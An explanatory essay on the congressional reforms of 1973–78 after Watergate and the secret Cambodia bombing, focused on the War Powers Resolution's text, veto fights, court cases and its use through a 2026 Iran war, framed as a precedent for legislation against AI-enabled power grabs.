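# Watergate-era reforms as a precedent for limits on executive power and for AI legislation

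## Watergate, the intelligence scandals and the ways Congress can bind a president

The Watergate-era reforms are the laws and oversight bodies that the United States Congress created between 1973 and 1978 in response to the Vietnam War, Watergate and a series of intelligence scandals. They limited a president's power to make war, spy at home, withhold money and declare emergencies, and they put watchdogs inside the executive branch. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department lawyer, told Harvard Law Today in 2022 that the reforms had on the whole been "remarkably successful", though he counted the law on war powers among the failures. Keith (2025), in *After Watergate, Congress curbed the presidency. Now, Trump is testing those limits*, reports the historian Bruce Schulman's view that the limits spurred a movement on the political right to restore executive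 power.

An AI-enabled power grab is the use of artificial intelligence by officials, military officers or company leaders to seize or keep power unlawfully. People who worry about this look to the 1970s because Congress responded to a series of scandals by placing binding limits on presidents, and the five decades since show how later presidents treated those limits.

### From Cambodia to the CIA reports

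Cambodia was officially neutral in the Vietnam War, but North Vietnamese forces kept bases along its border. On 15 March 1969 President Richard Nixon authorised the bombing of those bases and insisted on secrecy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) gives 3,875 B-52 missions up to May 1970, while the historian Eisenberg's *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* (2024) gives 3,695. The bombers took off for targets in South Vietnam, and a ground radar station then sent them the coordinates of targets in Cambodia. After each raid, Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews, burned the papers listing the real targets and filed a report listing the false ones.

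The North Vietnamese knew where the bombs were falling, but only a handful of leaders in Congress did. When the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon in March 1973 for its records of air operations in Cambodia, the Pentagon left out every B-52 raid before May 1970. Knight, who had by then left the Air Force and written to a senator, testified in July 1973. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary at the time of the raids, denied ordering any falsification until the committee released a memorandum from November 1969. TIME's *More Revelations on Bombing* reported that the memorandum showed he had approved the falsification.

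The secret bombing also contributed to the Watergate scandal. After the New York Times printed a short report on the raids in May 1969, the FBI tapped the telephones of 13 officials and four journalists without warrants, at the White House's request. *Operation MENU Begins*, an official history page from the Vietnam War Commemoration, presents this and similar actions as leading to Watergate.

Early on 17 June 1972 police arrested five men inside the Democratic National Committee's offices at the Watergate complex in Washington. The burglars had surveillance equipment and, according to the National Archives, evidence that tied them to President Nixon's re-election committee. The White House denied any connection, and Nixon won a landslide that November. In February 1973 the Senate set up a committee of inquiry by a vote of 77 to 0, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.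 John Dean, a former White House counsel, told the committee that the president had approved plans for a cover-up. Another former aide revealed that Nixon had recorded conversations in several White House rooms.

The tapes could settle the matter, and the fight over them showed how little Congress could compel on its own. Nixon refused the committee's subpoena, claiming executive privilege, a president's asserted right to keep internal communications confidential. The committee sued. The district court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the committee lost again on appeal, according to the U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*.

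Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor appointed by the Justice Department, also sought the tapes. On 20 October 1973 Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire him. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned rather than obey, and Solicitor General Robert Bork then carried out the order. Newspapers called the evening the Saturday Night Massacre. The firing gained Nixon very little. According to a chronology by UNC Libraries, he agreed to hand over tapes three days later, and a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, was in place by 1 November. Jaworski demanded more recordings, and on 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *United States v. Nixon* that the president had to surrender them for a criminal trial.

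By the end of July 1974, the House Judiciary Committee had adopted three articles of impeachment. On one of the White House tapes, recorded on 23 June 1972, Nixon planned to use the CIA to steer the FBI away from the Watergate burglary. Removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate, so Nixon needed 34 senators to stay in office. *Executive Accountability Legislation From Watergate to Trump* (Wehle and Garrity, 2021) recounts how members of his own party told him he did not have even half that number. He resigned on 9 August.

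The secret bombing of Cambodia played no part in Nixon's removal. The Judiciary Committee rejected an article of impeachment on it, with every Republican and nine Democrats voting against. Nobody disputed that the administration had deceived Congress. Some members thought secrecy was natural in wartime. Others, as Eisenberg reports, objected to punishing Nixon for the kind of conduct that earlier presidents had gotten away with and for which Congress shared the blame. That argument is a problem for anyone who relies on impeachment to enforce limits on war powers, since each unpunished precedent makes the next case harder to bring. Congress had already responded to the secret war with a statute, the War Powers Resolution of 1973.

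Another scandal broke under Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford. On 22 December 1974 the New York Times published Seymour Hersh's report that the CIA, which had no lawful role in domestic policing, had spied on antiwar activists and other dissidents inside the United States. Congress was about to seat many new members whom voters had elected to clean up government, and within weeks both chambers had opened inquiries.

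### What Congress enacted

*Lessons From Watergate* (Berger and Tausanovitch 2018), a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes most of the measures in the table. The origins of some of these measures predate the scandals.

| Year | Reform | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | War Powers Resolution | Time limits and reports to Congress when a president sends forces into hostilities |
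| 1974 | Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act | Curbs on a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has provided |
| 1974 | Federal Election Campaign Act amendments | Limits on campaign money; the Federal Election Commission |
| 1974 | Freedom of Information Act amendments | Deadlines for agencies; judges may check whether a document deserves its secret classification |
| 1974 | Hughes-Ryan Amendment | Presidential approval of covert CIA operations and reports on them to Congress |
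| 1974 | Privacy Act | Rules on how agencies collect, use and share personal records |
| 1976 | Government in the Sunshine Act | Public meetings for agencies that a board or commission runs |
| 1976 | National Emergencies Act | A formal procedure for emergencies, which lapse after a year unless the president renews them |
| 1976 | Tax Reform Act | Strict limits on who may see tax returns, with penalties |
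| 1976 | Fixed term for the FBI director | A ten-year term, to reduce political interference |
| 1976–77 | Senate and House intelligence committees | Permanent congressional oversight of the intelligence agencies |
| 1977 | Foreign Corrupt Practices Act | A ban on bribing foreign officials; accounting rules for companies |
| 1978 | Inspector General Act | Officials inside 12 agencies who audit and investigate them and report to both the agency head and Congress |
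| 1978 | Civil Service Reform Act | Protection of civil servants and whistleblowers from political reprisal |
| 1978 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | A secret court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the country |
| 1978 | Ethics in Government Act | Financial disclosure; a procedure for appointing special prosecutors |
| 1978 | Presidential Records Act | Public ownership of White House records |

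Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto and the Freedom of Information Act amendments over Ford's. The difficulty of overriding a veto and what Congress can do without an override both depend on the measure's form.

### Bills, resolutions and the veto

An ordinary law begins as a bill. It becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides his veto. A joint resolution follows the same path and has the same legal force, unless it proposes a constitutional amendment, in which case it does not go to the president. According to *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (Hudiburg 2025), a guide from Congress's research service, bills and joint resolutions differ mostly in how Congress uses them. Congress tends to choose a joint resolution to declare war, keep the government funded for a few more weeks, or disapprove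 of an executive action. A concurrent resolution also needs both chambers, but it never goes to the president and normally lacks the force of law. Congress uses it for its own business, such as adjournments and budget targets. Despite its title, the War Powers Resolution is as much a law as any act in the table, because it was a joint resolution.

A vetoed measure returns first to the chamber where it began, where it needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, in a recorded vote. If it falls short, it dies without a vote in the other chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2015).

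The president therefore needs the support of only slightly more than a third of one chamber to sustain a veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can block it. A measure backed by all 435 representatives and 66 senators would still fail because of 34 of the 535 members of Congress, about 6 per cent. Absences lower both thresholds. With 90 senators voting, 60 can override a veto and 31 can sustain it.

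Congress can override the veto of a president whose party holds a third of either chamber only if some of that party's members vote against him. It can also write its limits into a must-pass bill, such as annual defence or spending legislation, that a president cannot easily veto. In December 1970 it used an amendment to a defence spending bill to bar American ground troops from Cambodia and Laos. In June 1973 the threat of a wider cut-off of funds led Nixon to agree to stop bombing Cambodia by 15 August.

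### The legislative veto and *INS v. Chadha*

Reformers in the 1970s had a device that seemed better, the legislative veto, which is a clause in a statute that lets one or both chambers cancel an executive action without the president's signature. President Herbert Hoover wanted authority to reorganise government departments without a new law each time, and in 1929 he offered Congress a power of review in return. Congress took up the idea in 1932, and over the following decades presidents submitted 115 reorganisation plans, of which Congress disapproved 23. According to a count that appears in the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress wrote 295 veto procedures into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, including at least 163 procedures from 1970 to 1975.

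In his dissent in that case, Justice Byron White explained the appeal of the legislative veto. He argued that Congress cannot foresee every circumstance, so it has to leave many decisions to the executive. Without a veto, it must either try to write statutes that cover everything or delegate the power and hope the executive uses it well. The veto let Congress delegate power and still overrule how the executive used it. The War Powers Resolution let Congress end a military operation by concurrent resolution. The Impoundment Control Act let a president delay spending unless one chamber objected. The National Emergencies Act and the laws on arms and nuclear exports had similar clauses.

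If every member votes, Congress needs only 51 senators and 218 representatives to stop a president by concurrent resolution, compared with 67 and 290 to stop him by a law that he vetoes.

An immigration case ended the legislative veto. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who came from Kenya and held a British passport, entered the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa ran out in 1972. He conceded that the government could deport him, but the law allowed the attorney general to suspend deportation for people of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship. An immigration judge found in June 1974 that Chadha qualified. The same law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision. On 16 December 1975, three days before that power would have lapsed, the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five others, out of 340 cases.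 Members had no printed text of the resolution in front of them, and they passed it without debate or a recorded vote. The House did not send it to the Senate or the president.

The court ruled for Chadha by 7 to 2, according to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*. Chief Justice Warren Burger began with the text of the Constitution, which requires every bill to pass both chambers and go to the president. A further clause applies the same rule to any "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs both chambers, because James Madison had feared that Congress would avoid the president's veto by calling a law something else. Burger reasoned that the House had in substance legislated, because its vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. The attorney general now had to deport a man who would otherwise have stayed, and without the veto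 clause only a new law could have forced that result. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in four matters (impeachment by the House, and the Senate's impeachment trials, approval of appointments and approval of treaties). Deportation is not among them, and Burger held that the one-house veto's convenience did not make it constitutional.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on a narrower ground, that the House had judged six individuals as a court would. He was uneasy that Burger's reasoning would apparently invalidate every legislative veto. White shared this concern but objected more angrily. He argued that the Constitution neither authorises nor forbids the legislative veto, and that presidents had often accepted it in exchange for broad powers. He also thought a deportation case was too unrepresentative to justify striking down nearly 200 provisions.

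White's complaint about the bargain has a good deal of force, because the court struck out the House's veto but kept the rest of the section. The attorney general therefore retained the power to suspend deportations, while Congress lost its check on that power. Whether the rest of another statute would survive the loss of its veto depended on the statute's wording. The ruling did not address the War Powers Resolution directly, but its reasoning applies to any concurrent resolution meant to bind the executive. Since 1983, a Congress that wants to be sure of stopping a president has had to pass a bill or joint resolution and, if he vetoes it, override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. This requirement affected the votes over the Iran war of 2026.

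### Legal opinions, standing and sunset clauses

What a statute means in practice depends largely on who interprets it first. For a president, that is usually the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that tells the executive branch what the law allows it to do. In 1973, during Watergate, OLC concluded that prosecutors may not bring criminal charges against a sitting president, though no statute or court decision had established this. In 2019, Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, still treated OLC's position as binding on him.

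A court can reject such a reading, but only if someone with standing sues, meaning someone who has suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Chadha had standing because he faced deportation as a result of the House's vote, and a ruling against the veto clause would let him stay. A citizen who merely thought the clause unconstitutional would have lacked standing, even with a sound argument. Congress had used legislative vetoes for half a century before the Supreme Court ruled on them.

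Congress can also use a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless Congress renews it. The special-prosecutor provisions of the Ethics in Government Act, Congress's response to the firing of Cox, had one. They expired in 1999, and Justice Department regulations replaced them. By then, Goldsmith told Harvard Law Today, there was general agreement that the provisions had given prosecutors too much independence and too little accountability. A sunset clause puts the burden of winning a vote on those who want the provision to continue. When a limit on the president is due to expire, its defenders must pass a new law, possibly over his veto, while its opponents need only wait. When the expiring provision is a power the president wants to keep, such as a surveillance authority, he must go back to Congress.

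## The War Powers Resolution from 1973 to 2025

The War Powers Resolution works like a sunset clause for war. A president who sends forces into combat without the approval of Congress must end the operation after 60 days unless Congress votes to continue it. The Senate first tried a milder measure in 1969, when it passed a non-binding resolution that American forces should fight abroad only under a treaty, a statute or a concurrent resolution. Nixon sent troops into Cambodia the next year without authorisation from Congress. Congressional committees later called that decision the "initial impetus" for a binding law, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (1993).

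### What the text requires

In Section 2(c) of the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), Congress claimed that the Constitution lets a president send forces into hostilities on only three grounds: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. The executive branch has never accepted that list as complete. It also claims the power to rescue Americans abroad, protect embassies and carry out treaty commitments, as the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* explains. The resolution's later sections contain the duties that matter in practice.

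Section 3 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before he sends forces into hostilities. The House committee that drafted the clause wrote in its report that the president himself should ask members for their advice while the decision was still open, not just give them advance notice. But the final text does not specify whom he must consult, and nothing happens if he consults nobody. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter did not consult Congress before the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because the mission depended on surprise. President George H.W. Bush told congressional leaders about the 1989 invasion of Panama a few hours before it began.

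Section 4 requires the president to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The same requirement applies when combat-equipped forces enter a foreign country or substantially reinforce forces already there. Only deployments into actual or imminent hostilities, which section 4(a)(1) covers, start the 60-day clock.

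Section 5(b) sets a 60-day clock, which starts when a report of hostilities "is submitted or is required to be submitted", whichever comes earlier. The president must end the operation within that time unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorised the operation or extended the deadline by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He may take up to 30 more days, but only to withdraw the troops, and only if he certifies that their safety requires it.

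Section 5(c) lets Congress order forces home at any time by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. Section 8(a) closes a loophole from the Vietnam War, when the government cited years of military funding as proof that Congress approved of the fighting. A law, even one that funds the operation, now counts as authorisation only if it specifically authorises the use of force and "states that it is intended to constitute specific statutory authorization" under the Resolution. A treaty also needs a statute that meets the same test.

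### The veto and the objection from both sides

Nixon vetoed the measure on 24 October 1973, four days after he had ordered the firing of Archibald Cox. In his veto message (White House, *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542*, 1973), he welcomed the duty to consult but argued that the 60-day limit and the concurrent resolution took away powers that presidents held under the Constitution. He wrote that only a constitutional amendment could do that. He particularly objected that Congress could bind a president "merely by doing nothing and sitting still", without a debate or a recorded vote.

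He also expected the deadline to make crises worse, because an enemy would put off serious negotiations until the 60 days were up and a president might escalate to finish in time. Finally, he complained that the text was vague about when the 60-day rule applied and predicted "extreme confusion and dangerous disagreements" between the branches. The long argument over the word "hostilities" shows that he was right about this.

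Other opponents thought the measure gave presidents too much power. Senator Thomas Eagleton, a Democrat who had promoted war powers legislation since 1971, had supported a Senate bill based on the principle that Congress decides whether to go to war. The House bill let a president fight for 120 days before he needed approval. A conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions, settled on 60 days and left the Senate's principle in the statement of policy. In the debate that Teaching American History reprints as *Debate to Override President Richard Nixon's Veto of the War Powers Resolution* (1973), Eagleton called the result "the most dangerous piece of legislation" of his five years in the Senate. He said that any president could now start a war with a telephone call to congressional leaders, and that troops tend to stay once committed. Representative James Grover, a Republican,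 called the bill "a permanent Gulf of Tonkin resolution", after the broad approval for force that Congress had given President Lyndon Johnson in 1964.

Senator Jacob Javits, the bill's Republican sponsor, replied that presidents already claimed this power without any limit and would keep all of it if the veto stood.

Javits had the better case on the text. Under Section 8(d), the Resolution grants the president no authority that he would otherwise lack, so a war that would be unlawful without the Resolution is unlawful from its first day. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) accordingly describes the 60 days as a period in which Congress may authorise an operation that began without its approval. Eagleton was closer to right about practice, because short wars rarely forced Congress to decide anything. When Congress moved to start the clock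 over President Ronald Reagan's invasion of Grenada in October 1983, the White House answered that this was unnecessary because combat troops would leave within the time limit. They were gone in 51 days. The extra combat forces that Bush sent to Panama left within 55 days.

On 7 November 1973 the Senate overrode the veto by 75 votes to 18 and the House by 284 to 135. The House override needed 280 of the 419 votes cast, so it succeeded with four to spare. Eagleton suspected that many of his colleagues were voting to defeat Nixon, regardless of the bill's contents.

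The Congressional Research Service says every later president has treated the law as an unconstitutional infringement on his powers, but the record is somewhat less uniform. Carter called the law an "appropriate reduction" in presidential power in 1977, and in 1980 OLC advised that Congress may, as a general matter, put a 60-day limit on the use of force. Since then the executive branch has mostly argued that the limit did not apply to the particular operation, which avoids challenging the statute directly.

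### Reports that do not start the clock

The simplest way for a president to avoid the limit is to send Congress a report without saying that it concerns hostilities. Between 1975 and March 2017, presidents submitted 168 reports, and only one cited section 4(a)(1), the hostilities provision. President Gerald Ford sent it in May 1975, after American forces retook the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship seized by Cambodian patrol boats. The fighting was already over, so the citation did not constrain him. Other presidents have typically described their reports as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution, which lets them inform Congress without conceding that the law binds them or that the clock is running.

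Section 5(b) of the War Powers Resolution starts the 60-day clock when a report "is required", so under the text, the president's wording of the report does not affect the clock. But the resolution does not specify who decides whether a report was required. If the president denies that one was, Congress has to pass a law declaring that it was, and the president can veto that law.

Congress has only once passed a resolution declaring that section 4(a)(1) applied to a deployment. Reagan sent Marines to Lebanon in 1982 as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. He reported the deployment without citing section 4(a)(1), saying the force would not engage in combat. In late August 1983 fighting in Beirut killed two Marines, and he reported again, still without the citation. Congressional leaders then negotiated a compromise resolution with him. It declared that section 4(a)(1) had applied since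 29 August 1983 and authorised the Marines to stay for another 18 months. The Senate passed it by 54 to 46 and the House by 253 to 156.

Reagan thus signed a law that started the clock, and in return he was allowed to ignore the deadline for a year and a half. Congress still gained something, since members had to vote on the deployment and the permission had an end date. On 23 October a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and by the end of March 1984 Reagan had ended American participation, well before the permission expired.

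Grenada shows how easily such an effort can fail even with large majorities. The House voted 403 to 23, and the Senate 64 to 20, to declare that the clock had started on the day of the invasion. But the two chambers put the declaration in different bills, and neither version became law.

### Kosovo and the argument from funding

In March 1999 President Bill Clinton joined NATO allies in bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign in Kosovo, and the bombing lasted 78 days. Congress declined to formally authorise the bombing, as Lawfare recounts, but in May it passed an emergency spending law that covered the costs. OLC advised that this law was the authorisation required by section 5(b), although the law lacked the statement that section 8(a)(1) requires.

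The Justice Department's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000) sets out OLC's reasoning. Congress can approve a war through a spending law, as courts had accepted during Vietnam. One Congress cannot take that power from a later one, because the later Congress may always change or repeal an earlier statute. Section 8(a)(1) would therefore be unconstitutional if it meant that a spending law could authorise war only by using particular words. OLC instead read the section as a "background principle" for interpreting doubtful cases, which yields when a later Congress clearly intends to authorise a war. The office had taken much the same view in November 1973, within days of the override.

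Congress could surely authorise a war despite the 1973 law by saying so explicitly, but it is harder to find that intention in a vote for money. In *Mitchell v. Laird*, a 1973 case about Vietnam, a federal appeals court noted that a member may vote for funds to protect soldiers already in danger without approving of the war. OLC answered that Congress can pay for protection and withdrawal alone, as it did for Somalia in 1993, and that unlimited funds for a specific operation suggest consent. But the Congress of 1999 had just considered formal authorisation and declined to give it. The Senate had also written section 8(a)(1) specifically to stop courts from inferring consent to a war from its funding, so OLC's reading gives the section the least effect in the situation that prompted it.

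### The meaning of "hostilities"

The law does not define "hostilities", and presidents have made use of that omission since the early 1980s. The House committee chose the word over "armed conflict" because it was broader. Its report said that hostilities included a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" but where there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

Reagan's administration read "hostilities" much more narrowly. In 1981 it sent military advisers to help El Salvador's government fight guerrillas and filed no report, arguing that the advisers carried only sidearms for self-defence and would keep away from combat. In 1987 the navy began to escort Kuwaiti oil tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An Iraqi missile had already killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, and American forces later hit mines and exchanged fire with Iranians.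 The administration gave its sailors "imminent danger" pay but maintained that isolated incidents and defensive reactions were not hostilities. The Senate voted 50 to 41 to set aside an attempt to apply the War Powers Resolution.

President Barack Obama's administration extended the argument to an air campaign. In March 2011 American forces joined the intervention against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, and they were still taking part when the 60 days ran out in May. According to *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context* (Bomboy, 2026), Obama maintained that the operations were not "hostilities" in the law's sense. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this view before a Senate committee that June. He argued that the mission, the risk to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited.

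Koh's reading has some merit. The statute refers to introducing American forces "into hostilities", and Congress wrote it with Vietnam in mind, where hundreds of thousands of Americans fought on the ground. Using a few aircraft to support allies is far more limited. But the committee's definition of hostilities covers a stand-off before anyone has fired, and it is hard to see how a term that broad could exclude months of air strikes. Congress also passed the law partly in response to the bombing of Cambodia, which was itself an air campaign.

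In September 2025 President Donald Trump's administration began to attack boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, killing people on board. As the 60-day mark approached in early November, the administration told Congress that the limit did not apply, chiefly because the boats' crews could not endanger the American personnel who struck them from a distance. Koh had treated the low risk to Americans as one of four factors, but the administration made it the main argument. Section 4(a)(1) does not make danger to American personnel the test. If it did, a president could use drones and long-range missiles to wage war indefinitely against anyone unable to hit back, because the 60-day clock would never start.

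According to Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, the executive branch holds that a president may begin such operations on his own authority if they serve an important national interest and their expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of war in the constitutional sense. It generally defines war as long and substantial fighting that puts American personnel at significant risk. The argument relies heavily on the many times earlier presidents used force and Congress did little about it, so each operation that Congress lets pass becomes support for the next.

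### When presidents went to Congress

Presidents have asked Congress to approve the largest wars. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Bush sent about 350,000 troops to the region by the end of the year while telling Congress that hostilities were not imminent. On 8 January 1991 he asked Congress for a resolution of "support", avoiding the word "authority". "I don't think I need it," he told reporters the next day. Both chambers passed the authorisation on 12 January, in the form that section 8(a) prescribes, and combat began four days later. When Bush signed it, he said his view of the War Powers Resolution had not changed. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Dante Fascell nevertheless concluded that the law was "alive and well", because Congress had debated the war and approved it for a limited purpose.

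Congress authorised force again in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and in 2002, against Iraq. The House took up the 2001 measure by unanimous consent and allowed 17 hours of general debate on the 2002 measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025). In 2013 Obama asked Congress to approve strikes in Syria, but it did not act.

It is hard to say whether the law caused these requests, since a president about to fight a large war has other reasons to want Congress's support. The law did at least give Congress a standard form for its consent. Unlike the Lebanon resolution, the authorisations of 2001 and 2002 had no end date. In January 2020 Trump's administration cited the 2002 authorisation, which concerned Saddam Hussein's Iraq, to justify the drone strike in Baghdad that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

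### Why the courts stayed out

Members of Congress repeatedly asked judges to enforce the War Powers Resolution or to stop a president from going to war without congressional approval. The judges dismissed or refused each request without deciding whether the president had broken the law.

| Case | Operation | Members suing | Why the court declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982) | Advisers in El Salvador | 29 | Congress should determine whether there were hostilities |
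| *Lowry v. Reagan* (1987) | Tanker escorts in the Persian Gulf | 111 | A political question; the dispute was mainly with other legislators |
| *Dellums v. Bush* (1990) | Build-up before the Gulf War | 45 | Too early; no majority of Congress had sought relief |
| *Campbell v. Clinton* (1999–2000) | Bombing in the Kosovo war | 31 | The members lacked standing |

The judges relied on different legal grounds, but they shared a reluctance to help a minority in Congress win in court what it had failed to win by a vote. In *Crockett*, as many members of Congress asked to join the case on the president's side as had sued him. But the judges did not accept all of the government's claims. In *Dellums*, Judge Harold Greene refused to block the coming war but rejected the argument that the president alone could decide to start it.

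The courts' caution is understandable, but it has let Congress's silence count in the president's favour, when section 5(b) makes it count against him. In *Crockett*, Judge Joyce Hens Green explained that the section's automatic cut-off was meant to make the president seek approval, so that silence from Congress could never justify a war. She then dismissed the case partly because Congress had taken no action to show that it thought the law applied.

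Some courts have suggested that they might hear a war powers case if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse". Anderson thinks a resolution against the war could be evidence of one, even without the force of law. On this view, a vote by both chambers may be worth having even if a veto is certain.

### The repair of 1983 and the vetoes of 2019 and 2020

*INS v. Chadha* cast serious doubt on section 5(c). In October 1983, four months after the ruling, the Senate voted to replace the concurrent resolution in that section with a joint resolution. The House would not amend the War Powers Resolution itself, and the two chambers compromised on a separate provision.

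The provision gives a joint resolution that orders forces home a fast route through the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report it, after which any senator can move to take it from the committee. Senators cannot filibuster it, so it can pass by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The House has no such procedure for joint resolutions, so its leadership can usually keep one it opposes off the floor. A few House members can still force a vote on a concurrent resolution under the original 1973 rules, but a concurrent resolution cannot become law.

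In November 1993 the House used the old procedure to pass a resolution directing Clinton to withdraw troops from Somalia by the following March, though even its sponsor considered it non-binding. Congress then wrote the same deadline into a defence spending law, which Clinton signed.

The Senate first used its fast route successfully on 13 December 2018, when it passed a joint resolution to end American involvement in the Saudi-led war against the Houthi movement in Yemen. The House did not pass it before that Congress ended. Both chambers passed a new version in 2019, and Trump vetoed it. The Senate voted 53 to 45 to override him, 13 votes short of two-thirds. After the United States killed Soleimani, both chambers passed a joint resolution against hostilities with Iran that Congress had not authorised. Trump vetoed that too, and in May 2020 the Senate voted 49 to 44 to override him, again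 13 votes short.

The members who had opposed the war in Yemen later added limits on certain activities there to annual defence bills, and Trump accepted the limits because he needed the money and powers in those bills.

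## The Iran war of 2026 and the War Powers Resolution

On 28 February 2026 Trump began a war with Iran without asking Congress, when American forces struck the country in an operation that the administration named Epic Fury. The war was much larger than the one in Yemen, where American forces had mostly supported others who were fighting. By early May it had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026). Trump had little existing authority for the war, because Congress had repealed the 2002 Iraq authorisation in late 2025 and few lawyers accepted that the 2001 authorisation could cover Iran (Anderson, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, 2026).

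### The deadline of 1 May

Trump reported the strikes to Congress on 2 March. He used the customary phrase "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" and did not cite the hostilities provision, but under the resolution's text the 60-day limit still expired on 1 May. He apparently did not claim the 30 extra days the law allows for a safe withdrawal.

Instead, the administration relied on a ceasefire that Trump had ordered on 7 April. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that the ceasefire had stopped the 60-day clock. Punchbowl News reported that the White House said it had reset the clock, which Democrats and some Republicans disputed. The ceasefire came 36 days after the report, so pausing the clock would have left 24 days of fighting, while resetting it would have allowed another 60. Section 5(b) provides for neither, since a ceasefire is not among the events that lift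 the deadline.

On 1 May Trump sent Congress a letter with a third version, saying that the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated". By conceding that hostilities had begun, he gave up one of the executive branch's oldest defences and accepted that his March report was of the kind that starts the clock. His case then depended entirely on whether the hostilities had ended.

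The law also covers situations where involvement in hostilities is imminent. In 1975 the State Department defined these as situations with "a serious risk from hostile fire" to American forces, so the letter had to meet that test even on the executive branch's own reading. American ships had been blockading Iran's ports since 13 April, and the Supreme Court held in the *Prize Cases*, which arose from the Civil War, that proclaiming a blockade is conclusive evidence of a state of war. On 19 April a navy destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then boarded and seized. On the day of the letter, Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." Both sides fired in the first week of May, when the navy began an operation called Project Freedom to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats,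 so the administration could not argue, as it could about the April seizure, that only one side had fired. On 5 May General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

Earlier presidents had also divided long conflicts into short ones. Reagan treated each clash with Iran in the tanker war of 1987–88 as a separate, closed incident. Obama did much the same in the first weeks of the campaign against Islamic State in 2014, as did Joe Biden with strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. Brian Finucane, who co-wrote the Just Security article, calls the method "salami slicing". But those presidents typically filed a new report for each incident, and by early May Trump's administration had not publicly filed one for the blockade, the captured ship or Project Freedom. Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and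 distinct" from Epic Fury. If it was, the administration probably had to send Congress a new report, since a 2023 amendment requires one even for defensive clashes; otherwise, the original deadline had passed.

Trump also said on 1 May that it would be "totally unconstitutional" to make him seek approval after 60 days. His letter to Congress did not repeat the claim, and past Justice Department opinions undercut it. In 1993 OLC wrote that the time limit would not unconstitutionally restrict the president in most circumstances. Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, thinks Trump avoided open defiance because a lawsuit remained possible and he would need Congress more as the war went on. On this view the law still influences how a president conducts and describes a war, even if it does not end one. The Iran war is better evidence that the law affects how a president describes a war than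 how he conducts it, since Trump ordered the ceasefire more than three weeks before the deadline and the blockade continued past it.

### The votes in Congress

Opponents of the war in each chamber chose the kind of resolution that their leaders could not easily keep from a vote. Because of the compromise of 1983, that was a concurrent resolution in the House and a joint resolution in the Senate, so the two chambers spent the spring voting on different texts.

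Both chambers at first rejected every war powers resolution on Iran. By 19 May the Senate had blocked seven joint resolutions and the House had defeated two concurrent ones, by 212–219 and 213–214, according to FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group. That day the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take an eighth joint resolution, S.J.Res. 185, out of committee. The House's Republican leaders postponed a vote scheduled for the next day, apparently because they expected to lose it. The House then passed H.Con.Res. 86 on 3 June, by 215 to 208.

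Anderson attributes the change to the war's unpopularity, to Trump's decision to fight on past the 60-day deadline, and to primaries in which Trump-backed challengers had beaten sitting Republicans. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, for example, lost his primary to such a challenger about a month before he voted against the war. If Anderson is right about the deadline, it mattered politically even though Trump did not obey it.

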